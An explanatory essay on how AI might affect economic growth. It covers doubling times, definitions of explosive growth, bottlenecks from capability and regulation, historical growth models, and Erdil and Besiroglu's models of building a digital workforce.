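# AI and economic growth: what past doubling times suggest, and whether regulation or capability sets the limit

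## Growth rates, doubling times and what counts as a bottleneck

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. If AI systems could do most paid work, output might still take 20 or 30 years to double, or it might take 10, or 3. The outcome depends on how capable the systems become, and on land, electricity, management habits and law. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which would matter most.

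Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said informed opinion on AI's effect on growth ranges from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to peak growth of 1,000% a year or more. At 1,000%, the world economy would double about every three and a half months. Part of the gap comes from people using the same terms to mean different things. Wiblin's guest Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recalled a panel on which seven of ten speakers expected AI that can do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra asked some of them how both could be true, they switched to a much weaker idea of such an AI.

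### What the statistics count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. To avoid double counting, it includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so it rises only when people produce more things or better ones. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world, and growth rates for either normally refer to the real figure.

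GDP counts only what a country itself produces, so the imported part of AI investment does not add to it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI investment to support American growth in 2026 but expects that investment's large import content to offset the boost, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). This growth comes from people building things for AI, not from AI doing people's work, which is what the large growth forecasts are about.

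Output per person (total output divided by population) is a better guide to living standards than total output, which can rise simply because there are more people. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Open Philanthropy researcher Tom Davidson notes that many economists split world growth into population growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and growth of output per person at the "frontier", the countries with the most advanced technology. Frontier output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900.

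Economists divide growth into the part that comes from more labour, the part that comes from more capital, such as machines, buildings and computers, and a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP). If output rises by 3% in a year, and extra workers and equipment account for 2 percentage points of that, TFP growth is 1%. TFP reflects better management and measurement error as well as technology, though people often treat it as a measure of technology alone. AI could add to growth through labour, capital and TFP. A system that does a bookkeeper's job resembles an extra worker, the data centre it runs in is capital, and a better battery that it helps to invent would raise TFP.

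### Doubling times and explosive growth

At a steady growth rate *g*, output after *t* years is (1 + *g*)^*t* times what it was at the start. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

A rough shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage rate. It works well up to about 10% and then drifts.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 20 years (start = 1) |
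|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.8 |
| 7% | 10 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |
| 100% | 1 | about 1 million |

The IMF's October 2026 figures put world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. At those rates, output doubles in 20 to 23 years. Growth varies far more between countries. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the same forecasts put India's growth at 7.0%, which doubles output in ten years, and Japan's at 0.7%, which takes a century. A ten-year doubling is therefore not unusual for a country that is catching up, but the world would have to grow more than twice as fast as it does now to achieve one.

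Davidson uses "explosive growth" for annual growth of GWP above 30%. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI tightened the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing GWP with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a war or pandemic cut world output from 100 to 70 and it returned to 100 the next year, growth that year would be 43%, but the world would be no richer than before the disaster. They also require the growth to appear in official statistics of at least today's quality, including proper coverage of new products, so benefits that the statistics miss would not count.

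The 30% threshold for explosive growth is a convention, and growth below it can still be very fast. At 25% a year, world output would double in about three years, though that growth would not count as explosive. People who think explosive growth is unlikely may therefore expect very different futures, such as one with 3% growth forever or one with 12% growth.

### Level effects and growth effects

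Fast growth can be temporary or lasting. Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect and a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect.

Suppose AI eventually makes world output four times what it would otherwise have been, and then adds nothing more. If the whole gain arrives over 10 years, AI adds about 15% a year. With ordinary growth of 3%, output then grows about 18% a year and doubles in just over four years. If the gain arrives over 40 years, AI adds about 3.5% a year, total growth is around 6.6%, and output doubles in nearly 11 years. At the end of the 40 years, output is the same in both cases and growth is back to 3%. Neither case reaches the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth, which would require the fourfold gain to arrive within about six years.

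A growth effect can look trivial beside this. A permanent rise in annual growth from 3% to 4% would take more than 140 years to make the world four times as rich as it would otherwise have been, but the gap would keep widening after that.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a large enough level effect could produce explosive growth for a while, even if people still did some tasks and growth later returned to normal. They concede that the rise in output might take so many years that growth never became explosive. The speed of the rise therefore matters as much as its size, and it depends a lot on how quickly firms adopt the technology and whether the law lets them.

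### Transformative AI, and the "if" in its definition

Much of the debate uses the term "transformative AI", which Cotra defined for her 2020 report on AI timelines. She wanted to describe AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution without settling whether it would be one program or many, or whether it would have feelings. So she defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she described this as the doubling time falling from about 25 years to two and a half. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she described it as annual growth rising from 2 to 3% to 20 to 30%. The two versions do not quite match, since growth of 20% a year doubles output in 3.8 years, but the upper end of the growth range coincides with the threshold for explosive growth.

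The definition's tenfold acceleration assumes that the software is "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it", as the essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes it. Cotra explained this assumption to the Future of Life Institute by imagining developers who simply sold their systems in a free market. Real developers might instead direct the systems towards military advantage, for instance, in which case the full growth would never appear.

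Transformative AI, in this sense, could therefore exist while world output kept growing at 3% a year. A forecast of when it will arrive concerns what AI could do for growth, not what people will permit and adopt. *Against GDP as a metric* argues that growth is an effect of AI capabilities and comes some time after them, so ordinary growth is weak evidence that capabilities are lacking.

The word "profitable" is ambiguous, though. If an AI system can read medical scans well and cheaply, but the law requires a licensed doctor to check and sign every reading, the system may save a hospital almost nothing, while in the free market Cotra describes it would save a great deal. The free-market interpretation seems closer to what Cotra meant, and it is more useful because it keeps the effect of law out of the measure of AI capability. Even so, law can affect capability as well as use. According to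 Epoch AI's summary of the 2020 report, Cotra thought the report's model overstated the chance of transformative AI arriving soon, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation.

### Four kinds of bottleneck

A bottleneck is the constraint that, if loosened, would raise growth most at a given time. Suppose a city's architects can design 10,000 homes a year, its planning office approves 2,000, and its builders have crews for 3,000. The city gets 2,000 homes a year, and would get no more if AI let the architects design a million. If the planning office approved every application, the city would get 3,000, and crews would become the bottleneck. This is a level effect, meaning that annual output rises once, by half, and then stays there until someone trains more builders or makes robots that can build. If the city had crews for only 1,500 homes to begin with, relaxing the same planning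 rules would add nothing.

The possible bottlenecks on AI-driven growth fall into four groups. The most obvious is capability. AI systems may be unable to do a job, unable to do it reliably, or able to do it only at a price above a human wage. *Against GDP as a metric* describes a hypothetical human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which would be a scientific triumph but would replace very few workers.

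Physical inputs and the tasks that AI leaves to people can also be bottlenecks. Chips, power stations, land and factories would be scarce even without legal restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated human workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Manufacturers can add hardware, but the supply of land is largely fixed, and more hardware can't replace people in services where customers insist on a human being.

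Slow adoption limits growth in a different way. Firms have to design products around a new technology, test them, build plants and retrain staff, and established companies may hold markets that are hard to enter. These delays spread the eventual gain over more time without necessarily shrinking it. As in the fourfold example, that alone can reduce growth from 18% to 6.6%.

"Regulation" covers two things that people often confuse. Sector regulation means an industry's rules that predate AI and apply whether a person or an AI does the work, such as zoning, drug approval and professional licensing. AI regulation means rules specifically about building, training or using AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu's examples include restrictions on very large training runs and bans on AI in particular activities. Either kind could change without the other. A government could repeal all its AI laws and leave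 the planning office approving 2,000 homes a year. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they mean rules on training and deploying AI, so someone could agree with them and still worry that sector regulation will limit growth.

Some delays have both regulatory and physical causes. Drug development is slow partly because regulators require trials and partly because researchers have to wait to see what a drug does in the human body. Cotra thinks AI would speed up the search for promising drugs even if testing on animals and people stayed as slow as it is now. To find out how much of the remaining wait is regulatory, one can ask how long a careful company would still spend on testing if the approval rule disappeared. That time is due to physical limits.

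Naming a bottleneck does not establish how much it would slow growth. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change tend to argue from general experience that unforeseen obstacles will arise. People who expect fast change reply that a specific obstacle might bring growth down from a peak of 1,000% without holding it to 2%, or even 10%. Neither position is much use without an estimate of the growth rate a given constraint would allow.

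### How easily one thing replaces another

Any such estimate depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If butter becomes 10% more expensive relative to olive oil, and a household that cooks with both cuts its ratio of butter to oil by about 20%, the elasticity is roughly 2. If the household cuts the ratio by only 5%, the elasticity is about 0.5. For left and right shoes it is zero, because people need one of each, whatever the prices.

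When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, but below 1 each input is needed and the scarcest one limits output. The same holds for tasks. Suppose a café's staff spend half their time making sandwiches and half serving customers, and a machine takes over the sandwiches at no cost. The staff can now serve all day, so the café can sell twice as many sandwiches, but no more, however fast the machine runs, because somebody has to serve each one. If customers would accept hastier service in return for cheap sandwiches, the elasticity would be above zero and the café could sell more than that.

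The effect of partial automation on output depends heavily on how easily capital can substitute for labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the American economy that put this elasticity at 0.45 to 0.87. If machines do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, their formula gives a rise in output of about 3.5 times at the bottom of that range and about 200 times at the top. The upper figure should not be taken literally, since no real machine works in unlimited quantity, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that this assumption inflates the result most when tasks are easiest to substitute. The elasticity estimates are also based on how firms have traded workers against past machines, which could do only a small part of what a worker does, so they may be a poor guide to machines that can do most of it.

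## What the history of growth suggests about another acceleration

World output now doubles about every two decades. In the Middle Ages a doubling took centuries, and before farming it took many thousands of years. People who expect AI to speed up growth often begin with this history because it shows that growth rates can change enormously. Sceptics tend to stress the last 150 years, in which the growth rate of the richest countries has hardly changed.

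### Two thousand years of doublings

In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 1. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

| Years to double | Doubling ended | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 1000 | 0.07% |
| 600 | 1570 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 1765 | 0.35% |
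| 100 | 1860 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 1900 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 1940 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1960 | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1975 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1995 | 3.5% |

Christiano took the numbers from the economist Brad DeLong's long-run estimates, and they closely match the table in DeLong's *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). DeLong's preferred series multiplies modern output per person by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that nobody could buy in 1800. Christiano used the series without that adjustment, which would add two doublings after 1800 but leave the pattern much the same.

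The list stops at 1995, partway through a doubling. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which models the same history for Open Philanthropy, puts output in 2019 at $73.6 trillion in the same 1990 dollars. Combined with DeLong's data, that figure suggests the doubling ended around 2016, after about 20 years. At the growth rates the IMF forecasts, the next should end in the late 2030s. Doubling times therefore fell from a thousand years to 15, then rose to about 20, where they have stayed for half a century.

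Christiano knew about the slowdown but still thought "the smart money" was on acceleration resuming. In his illustration, the world economy doubles in the ten years to 2035, doubles again in the five years to 2040, and soon after that doubles every year. He had little idea whether the process would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A 2025 start now looks doubtful because world growth has not yet picked up.

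A commenter on the post suggested that growth may already have peaked. Before the 1960s, the economy was always growing faster after three more doublings, but since then three doublings have left it growing more slowly. Christiano replied that his series, which leaves out the new goods, shows lower growth than the one the commenter used. The problem remains, though, because growth in his series also fell, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to a little over 3% in the 1990s.

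### Hanson's growth modes

One explanation for the list is that the economy grows at a steady rate for a very long time and then shifts to a much faster one. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted such a model to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most came from DeLong's preferred series. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates, of about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

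Each "mode" in the model is an economy growing exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, total output is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The number *a* sets how abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode. A high value makes the switch almost immediate, and a value near zero spreads it over a long period. Hanson chose the doubling times, starting dates and values of *a* that made the curve best fit the data.

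| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 9.2 by about 2000 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best curve of smooth acceleration. Its doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is much shorter than the 15 years or so that a doubling took when Hanson wrote, because in the model the change from farming to industry is so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it.

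To estimate how fast a further mode might be, Hanson assumed that the next shift would resemble the earlier ones. Farming cut the doubling time by a factor of 246 (224,000 years divided by 909), and industry cut it by a factor of 144. Hanson also used a comparison from before there was any economy, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, which is 152 times as long as hunting's doubling time. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of these three factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

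The date comes from a similar assumption, that industry will last for about as many doublings as the modes before it. If it lasted for as many as farming or hunting, a faster mode should have replaced it in 1976 or 1996, but none did. Hanson also tried counting only the growth in each mode's own part of the economy, and only while that part was the larger one, which moved the dates to 2067 and 2075.

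This extrapolation rests on two transitions in human history, and the growth rate before the first depends on a couple of very uncertain population figures. The third comparison does not measure output. The result also depends on the form of the model. When Hanson added four exponential curves together, the fit was almost as good (an average error of 1.8%), but the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. His first attempt, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), had given a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

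Hanson tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict output growth in the 20th century. Output grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the model with gradual transitions predicted 22-fold. Hanson preferred the second model anyway, but its predictions have been poor since. It implies that farming and industry contributed equally in 2020, which would have put world growth at about 5.5% that year and rising towards 11 or 12%. Actual growth in the mid-2020s is a little over 3%, and DeLong's adjustment for new goods would probably add less than a percentage point.

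### More people, more ideas, more people

Other researchers see one continuous process where Hanson sees separate modes. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), built it from two assumptions. The first is that everyone can use an idea at the same time, so a larger population has more inventors and each invention benefits more people. The second comes from Thomas Malthus: technology limits how many people the land can feed, so better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones. Together they make the growth rate of the population *P* proportional to its size:

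(1/*P*) × d*P*/d*t* = *aP*

Under this rule, each time the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 200 years, the next takes 100 and the one after that 50. Those times add up to 400 years, by which point the population would be infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant and the population remains finite.

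Kremer found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population over most of history. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological progress. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on the shape of a single curve, though there were only a handful of such societies. For output, the effect seems weaker than proportional. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that each doubling of the world economy raised its growth rate by about 40 to 70%. If that pattern continued, output would still become infinite about 200 years after growth reached 1% a year.

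A prediction of this kind has just failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 population estimates and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes the conference in Vienna that marked the day. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve beat many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993.

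Roodman extended the idea by adding chance. In his model, a shock such as the Black Death shrinks the economy, which also slows its later growth. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and then simulated 10,000 possible histories. Because of chance, some simulated economies took off before 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000. In simulations that started from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

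Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that matters more as growth speeds up, such as the time people need to adopt an innovation. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and the range of possible futures is wide, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

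He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and since 1990 it has been consistently low compared with them. The model therefore fails to capture both the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown, the two episodes that matter most for predicting another acceleration. The range of 16 years assumes that the model is right, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

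The model has a basis in economic theory. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each, taking it from 2 to 6. Tripling all four raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because the economy can spend its output on better technology as well as on more machines.

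### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to extra people, and for most of history it did. In DeLong's figures, world output grew about sevenfold between the year 1 and 1750, as population more than quadrupled and output per person rose by only about 60%. DeLong estimated incomes before 1820 from population growth, so this split between population and income is partly an assumption, but historians broadly agree that most people stayed close to subsistence.

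In the 19th and 20th centuries, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, although they could afford more. Fewer children died young, schooling became more important and expensive, and women had better-paid work to give up. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since halved. More output now mostly makes people richer instead of increasing the population, so it does much less to increase the number of inventors. AI that could do research might restore the feedback loop between output and invention, since companies can build computers much faster than parents can raise children.

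The change in family size explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not, at least directly, most of the slowdown since the 1970s. In DeLong's figures, world growth fell from 4.7% a year between 1950 and 1975 to 3.3% between 1975 and 2000. Slower population growth accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of the drop. Nearly all the rest was slower growth in output per person, probably in part because Western Europe and Japan had finished rebuilding after the war and caught up with much American technology.

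### How much the early figures can bear

The Romans held censuses, but nobody tried to estimate national income systematically until at least the 17th century, according to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*. Modern estimates of ancient GDP agree largely because they share sources. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer, and Kremer took his, back to 10,000 BC, from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The other main series, by the economist Angus Maddison, also draws heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). McEvedy and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," which suggests that some of their figures were guesses.

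Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The errors in such estimates could be very large. Most authorities put the world's population in 5000 BC at about 5 million, but DeLong mentions one estimate of about 40 million. Starting from 5 million, population would have doubled about every 1,000 years between then and the year 1, compared with about every 2,400 years starting from 40 million.

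Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change around the time of the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as thousands of years of steady acceleration. DeLong's own series gives this some support. In it, output doubled about every 970 years between 5000 BC and the year 1, and about every 900 years between then and 1500, so the growth rate barely changed. By AI Impacts' estimate, growth should have become at least ten times faster over those 6,500 years, because output grew more than a hundredfold.

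If the data start in 10,000 BC instead, growth appears to accelerate. Output took about 1,800 years to double on average before the year 1, and half as long afterwards. But this depends on DeLong's estimate of output in the year 1. If true output that year was twice his estimate, growth slowed down afterwards.

Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the data between the year 1 and 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. He thought this should make people less certain, but not make them favour sudden jumps. A model with three separate modes has more parameters, so it should fit better, but it fits the period since 1500 badly. That period has the best data, and growth rose repeatedly during it. This is a good argument against an abrupt jump but a weaker one against a single slow transition, because world growth would also have risen gradually for a couple of centuries if industry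 began in Britain and then spread from country to country.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, argued in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* that the dispute matters less than it seems to, because if growth has jumped to a faster mode before, it could do so again. He conceded that his case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker on this view. How much weaker depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of the economy. Two jumps in the last 12,000 years imply a chance of only about 2% per century. But the economy doubled only eight or nine times in each of Hanson's earlier modes, and it has doubled at least that many times since industry began, so by that count another jump is overdue. Counting in doublings makes more sense if jumps come from people trying out new ideas, because people try more of them in a bigger economy. There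 have been too few jumps to tell which count is right.

### A century and a half of 2% growth

The best evidence against another acceleration is much more recent and better measured. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since around 1870. In that time Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and none of these moved growth away from 2% for long. Many of them must have looked as revolutionary as AI does now. AI may also be one of the inventions that an economy needs just to keep growing at its usual rate.

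In defense of the long view, Roodman points out that the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model produces steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate. The model therefore describes the last century without explaining why progress was steady. Davidson argues that growth has sped up a great deal over history, so even someone who trusts none of the models should give another acceleration some probability. A forecaster in 1700 who relied on the steadiness of the previous few centuries would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

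All of the American record also comes from a time when higher incomes no longer led to more people. The record is good evidence about inventions that make human workers more productive, and AI that does only this will probably leave growth near 2%. But it is much weaker evidence about AI that could replace workers and researchers, because no earlier invention did that across most of the economy.

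### The fastest growth that countries have achieved

Some countries have grown much faster than the world as a whole. The figures here are approximate.

| Economy | Period | Annual growth | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | early 1960s to mid-1990s | 8 to 9% | 8 to 9 |
| China | 1978 to about 2010 | 10% | 7 |
| United States | 1941 to 1943 | 18% | 4 |
| Guyana | 2022 | over 60% | under 1.5 |

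South Korea and China grew quickly because they were poor and could adopt technology that other countries had already developed. Both invested a very large share of their income, and millions of people moved from farms to factories, where they produced far more. Growth slows as a country uses up these opportunities. The IMF forecasts that China's growth will fall from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2027, which would lengthen its doubling time from 14 years to about 18 (SteelOrbis, *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*, 2026).

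The American wartime boom happened because the Depression had left workers and factories idle, and the government put them to work with huge orders for weapons. Output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, then fell after the orders stopped. Guyana, which has fewer than a million people, has grown rapidly because it began pumping oil from a giant offshore field in 2019. Growth that depends on one resource can reverse just as suddenly. The IMF expects output to fall in 2026 by 16.7% in Kuwait and 15.6% in Qatar because of the war in the Gulf, according to Khaleej Times.

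None of these booms is a close parallel to AI. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, and few countries now have a fifth of their workers idle. But China, a very large economy, built homes, factories and power stations fast enough to double its output every seven years for three decades, using human workers. That makes it hard to argue that construction and training alone would limit an AI-driven economy to 3 or 4% growth. No large economy has sustained growth near the 30% a year that counts as explosive, though, so there is no precedent for whether construction could keep up that fast.

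### What this history can say about AI

Growth has been as high as about 3% a year for less than a century, which rules out the common argument that much faster growth is impossible because the rate has always been about 3%. In Hanson's account of how a new growth mode begins, parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly all of them slow down once they are big enough to depend on the rest of the economy. Very occasionally, one keeps its speed and raises the growth rate of the whole economy.

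Christiano gives an example of how this could happen with AI. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to total growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about 10 points one or two years later. How fast a small AI sector is growing is therefore a poor guide to whether overall growth will accelerate. It matters more whether the sector can keep that pace once it needs a large share of the world's electricity, land and workers.

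The history of growth cannot show whether regulation or capability would limit another acceleration. World output figures measure what people produced, not what stopped them from producing more. In the earlier example of the city, a steady 2,000 new homes a year could reflect the limits of either the planning office or the builders. The Industrial Revolution brought new machines along with new laws and institutions, and historians still disagree about which mattered more. Some rules failed to stop it, including Britain's ban on exporting machinery. But the acceleration of the 19th century came before most modern zoning, drug approval and professional licensing, so it cannot show how well such rules would hold back a new one. The slowdown since the 1970s is also hard to interpret, because regulation grew while birth rates fell, catch-up growth ran out and, perhaps, new ideas became harder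 to find.

National histories are more informative. China's boom began after the government let farmers sell part of their harvest privately and opened the country to private and foreign firms. Much of the technology China then adopted had been available elsewhere for decades, so the old rules had been reducing its growth by several percentage points a year. Removing them produced growth of 10% only because China had so much existing technology to adopt. The same reforms would have raised growth far less in a country that already used the best technology.

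## The case that capable AI would bring explosive growth

A company can use the income from its machines to buy more machines, but it can't expand the supply of people that way. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines, buildings and computers are accumulable. Labour was too, until families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

AI that could do people's jobs would make it possible to accumulate labour again. Firms could invest in AI workers as they now invest in machines, and those workers could build chips, power stations and more AI workers. People who expect explosive growth think a shortage of labour limits world growth to about 3% a year. They therefore see AI's limited capability as the main obstacle to an economy that doubles every few years.

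### Where the 30% debate began

Open Philanthropy looked into explosive growth to test an estimate by Cotra, whose draft report put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. A good economic argument against growth of 20 to 30% a year would have shown that her estimate was too high. Davidson looked for such an argument in 2021 and did not find one. His report set the 30% threshold that most of the later debate has used.

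Davidson asks readers to imagine that Google announces robots able to do any job for less than a human worker costs. Higher output would pay for more robots, and some of the robots would find ideas that raised output further. This is Kremer's loop with robots in place of people. Davidson also examined models that economists had built to explain the last century's steady growth, and found that they typically predicted explosive growth once capital could easily replace labour.

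Partial automation has weaker effects. In one model that Davidson reviewed, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while, and a lasting increase requires either automating new tasks constantly or automating every task. Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century above 30%, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth above a third, so the chance of both is more than 10%. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident. They thought explosive growth was about as likely as not if such AI arrives this century, and called estimates below 20% unreasonably low.

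### Why growth would keep accelerating

Erdil and Besiroglu make much of their case with two models. One combines ideas and capital:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is total factor productivity, which stands for ideas, and *K* is capital. Labour does not appear because AI workers count as capital. The exponent *β* measures how much output rises when capital grows and ideas stay the same. Copying every factory, along with its AI workers, should double output, which would make *β* equal to 1. A shortage of land, or of anything else that nobody can copy, would lower *β*.

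Ideas come from research spending, *I*:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

The left side is the growth rate of technology, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *λ* measures how much extra spending speeds up research, and *φ* measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. The ratio *λ*/*φ* is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1%. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates this ratio at about 0.32 for the American economy.

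Suppose output rises by 1%, and spending on capital and research rises with it. The extra capital eventually raises output by *β*%, and the extra ideas raise it by another 0.32%. If those add up to more than 1%, each increase in output leads to a bigger one, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is

*λ*/*φ* + *β* > 1

so *β* only has to exceed 0.68. In today's economy the exponent on capital is about 0.3, because labour accounts for the other 0.7, and the sum is only 0.62. With AI workers it could be as high as 1.32.

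Meeting the condition does not make growth fast immediately. If *β* is 1 and doubling research spending doubles the flow of ideas, the growth rate in this model rises by about 18% each time output doubles. Growth would take about 125 years to reach 30% a year if it started at 3%, and a little under 30 years if it started at 10%. For explosive growth this century, something else has to raise growth first, and the obvious candidate is how quickly companies could build the AI workforce.

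### How fast companies could build a workforce

Erdil and Besiroglu's other model assumes no new ideas at all. Output depends on the number of workers, *L*, and on other capital, *K*, while technology stays fixed:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

The economy saves part of its output each year and invests about 70% of those savings in digital workers and the rest in other capital, the split that produces the fastest long-run growth.

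The model's price for a digital worker is based on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Hardware that could do as many cost about $15,000 in 2023. In the model's data, an American worker uses about $390,000 of capital and produces about $110,000 of output a year. When digital workers cost only $15,000 each, it makes sense to build many of them and give each one little equipment. In the model, each gets about $6,400 of equipment and produces about $32,000 of output a year.

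With capable AI, each dollar invested in workers and equipment would produce $1.50 of output a year, compared with 29 cents per dollar of capital in the American economy. If the economy saved a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country, each dollar of capital would pay for another 30 cents of capital a year, so the economy would grow by 30%.

The result is sensitive to the price of a worker. With the same saving rate, and before allowing for wear, the formula gives:

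| Cost of a digital worker | Annual growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12 |
| $50,000 | 13% | 5.7 |
| $15,000 | 30% | 2.6 |
| $5,000 | 65% | 1.4 |

The top row shows the result if the brain does ten times as many calculations as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates. They accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices.

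Their hardware figures are now dated. They used Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and did roughly 4,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second. Nvidia's later B200 does about 9,000 trillion for $30,000 to $40,000. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, as they assumed for the H100, one B200 could support 3.6 digital workers at about $10,000 each. But servers, networking, buildings and power connections can double or triple that cost, so $20,000 to $30,000 per worker is more realistic. Growth of 30% would then need a saving rate of 24 to 32%, compared with a world saving rate of about 27%.

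Depreciation makes the target harder to reach. The model treats it as negligible, although the price of a digital worker is based on a chip lasting three years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if about 30% of all capital wore out each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. If a digital worker costs $25,000, the economy saves 27% of its output, and a quarter of AI hardware and 5% of other capital wear out each year, the formula gives growth of about 9%, which would double output in eight years. If the cost then fell to $10,000, growth would be about 35%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost would fall to $10,000 in a little over three years, though a rush to build digital workers could push chip prices up.

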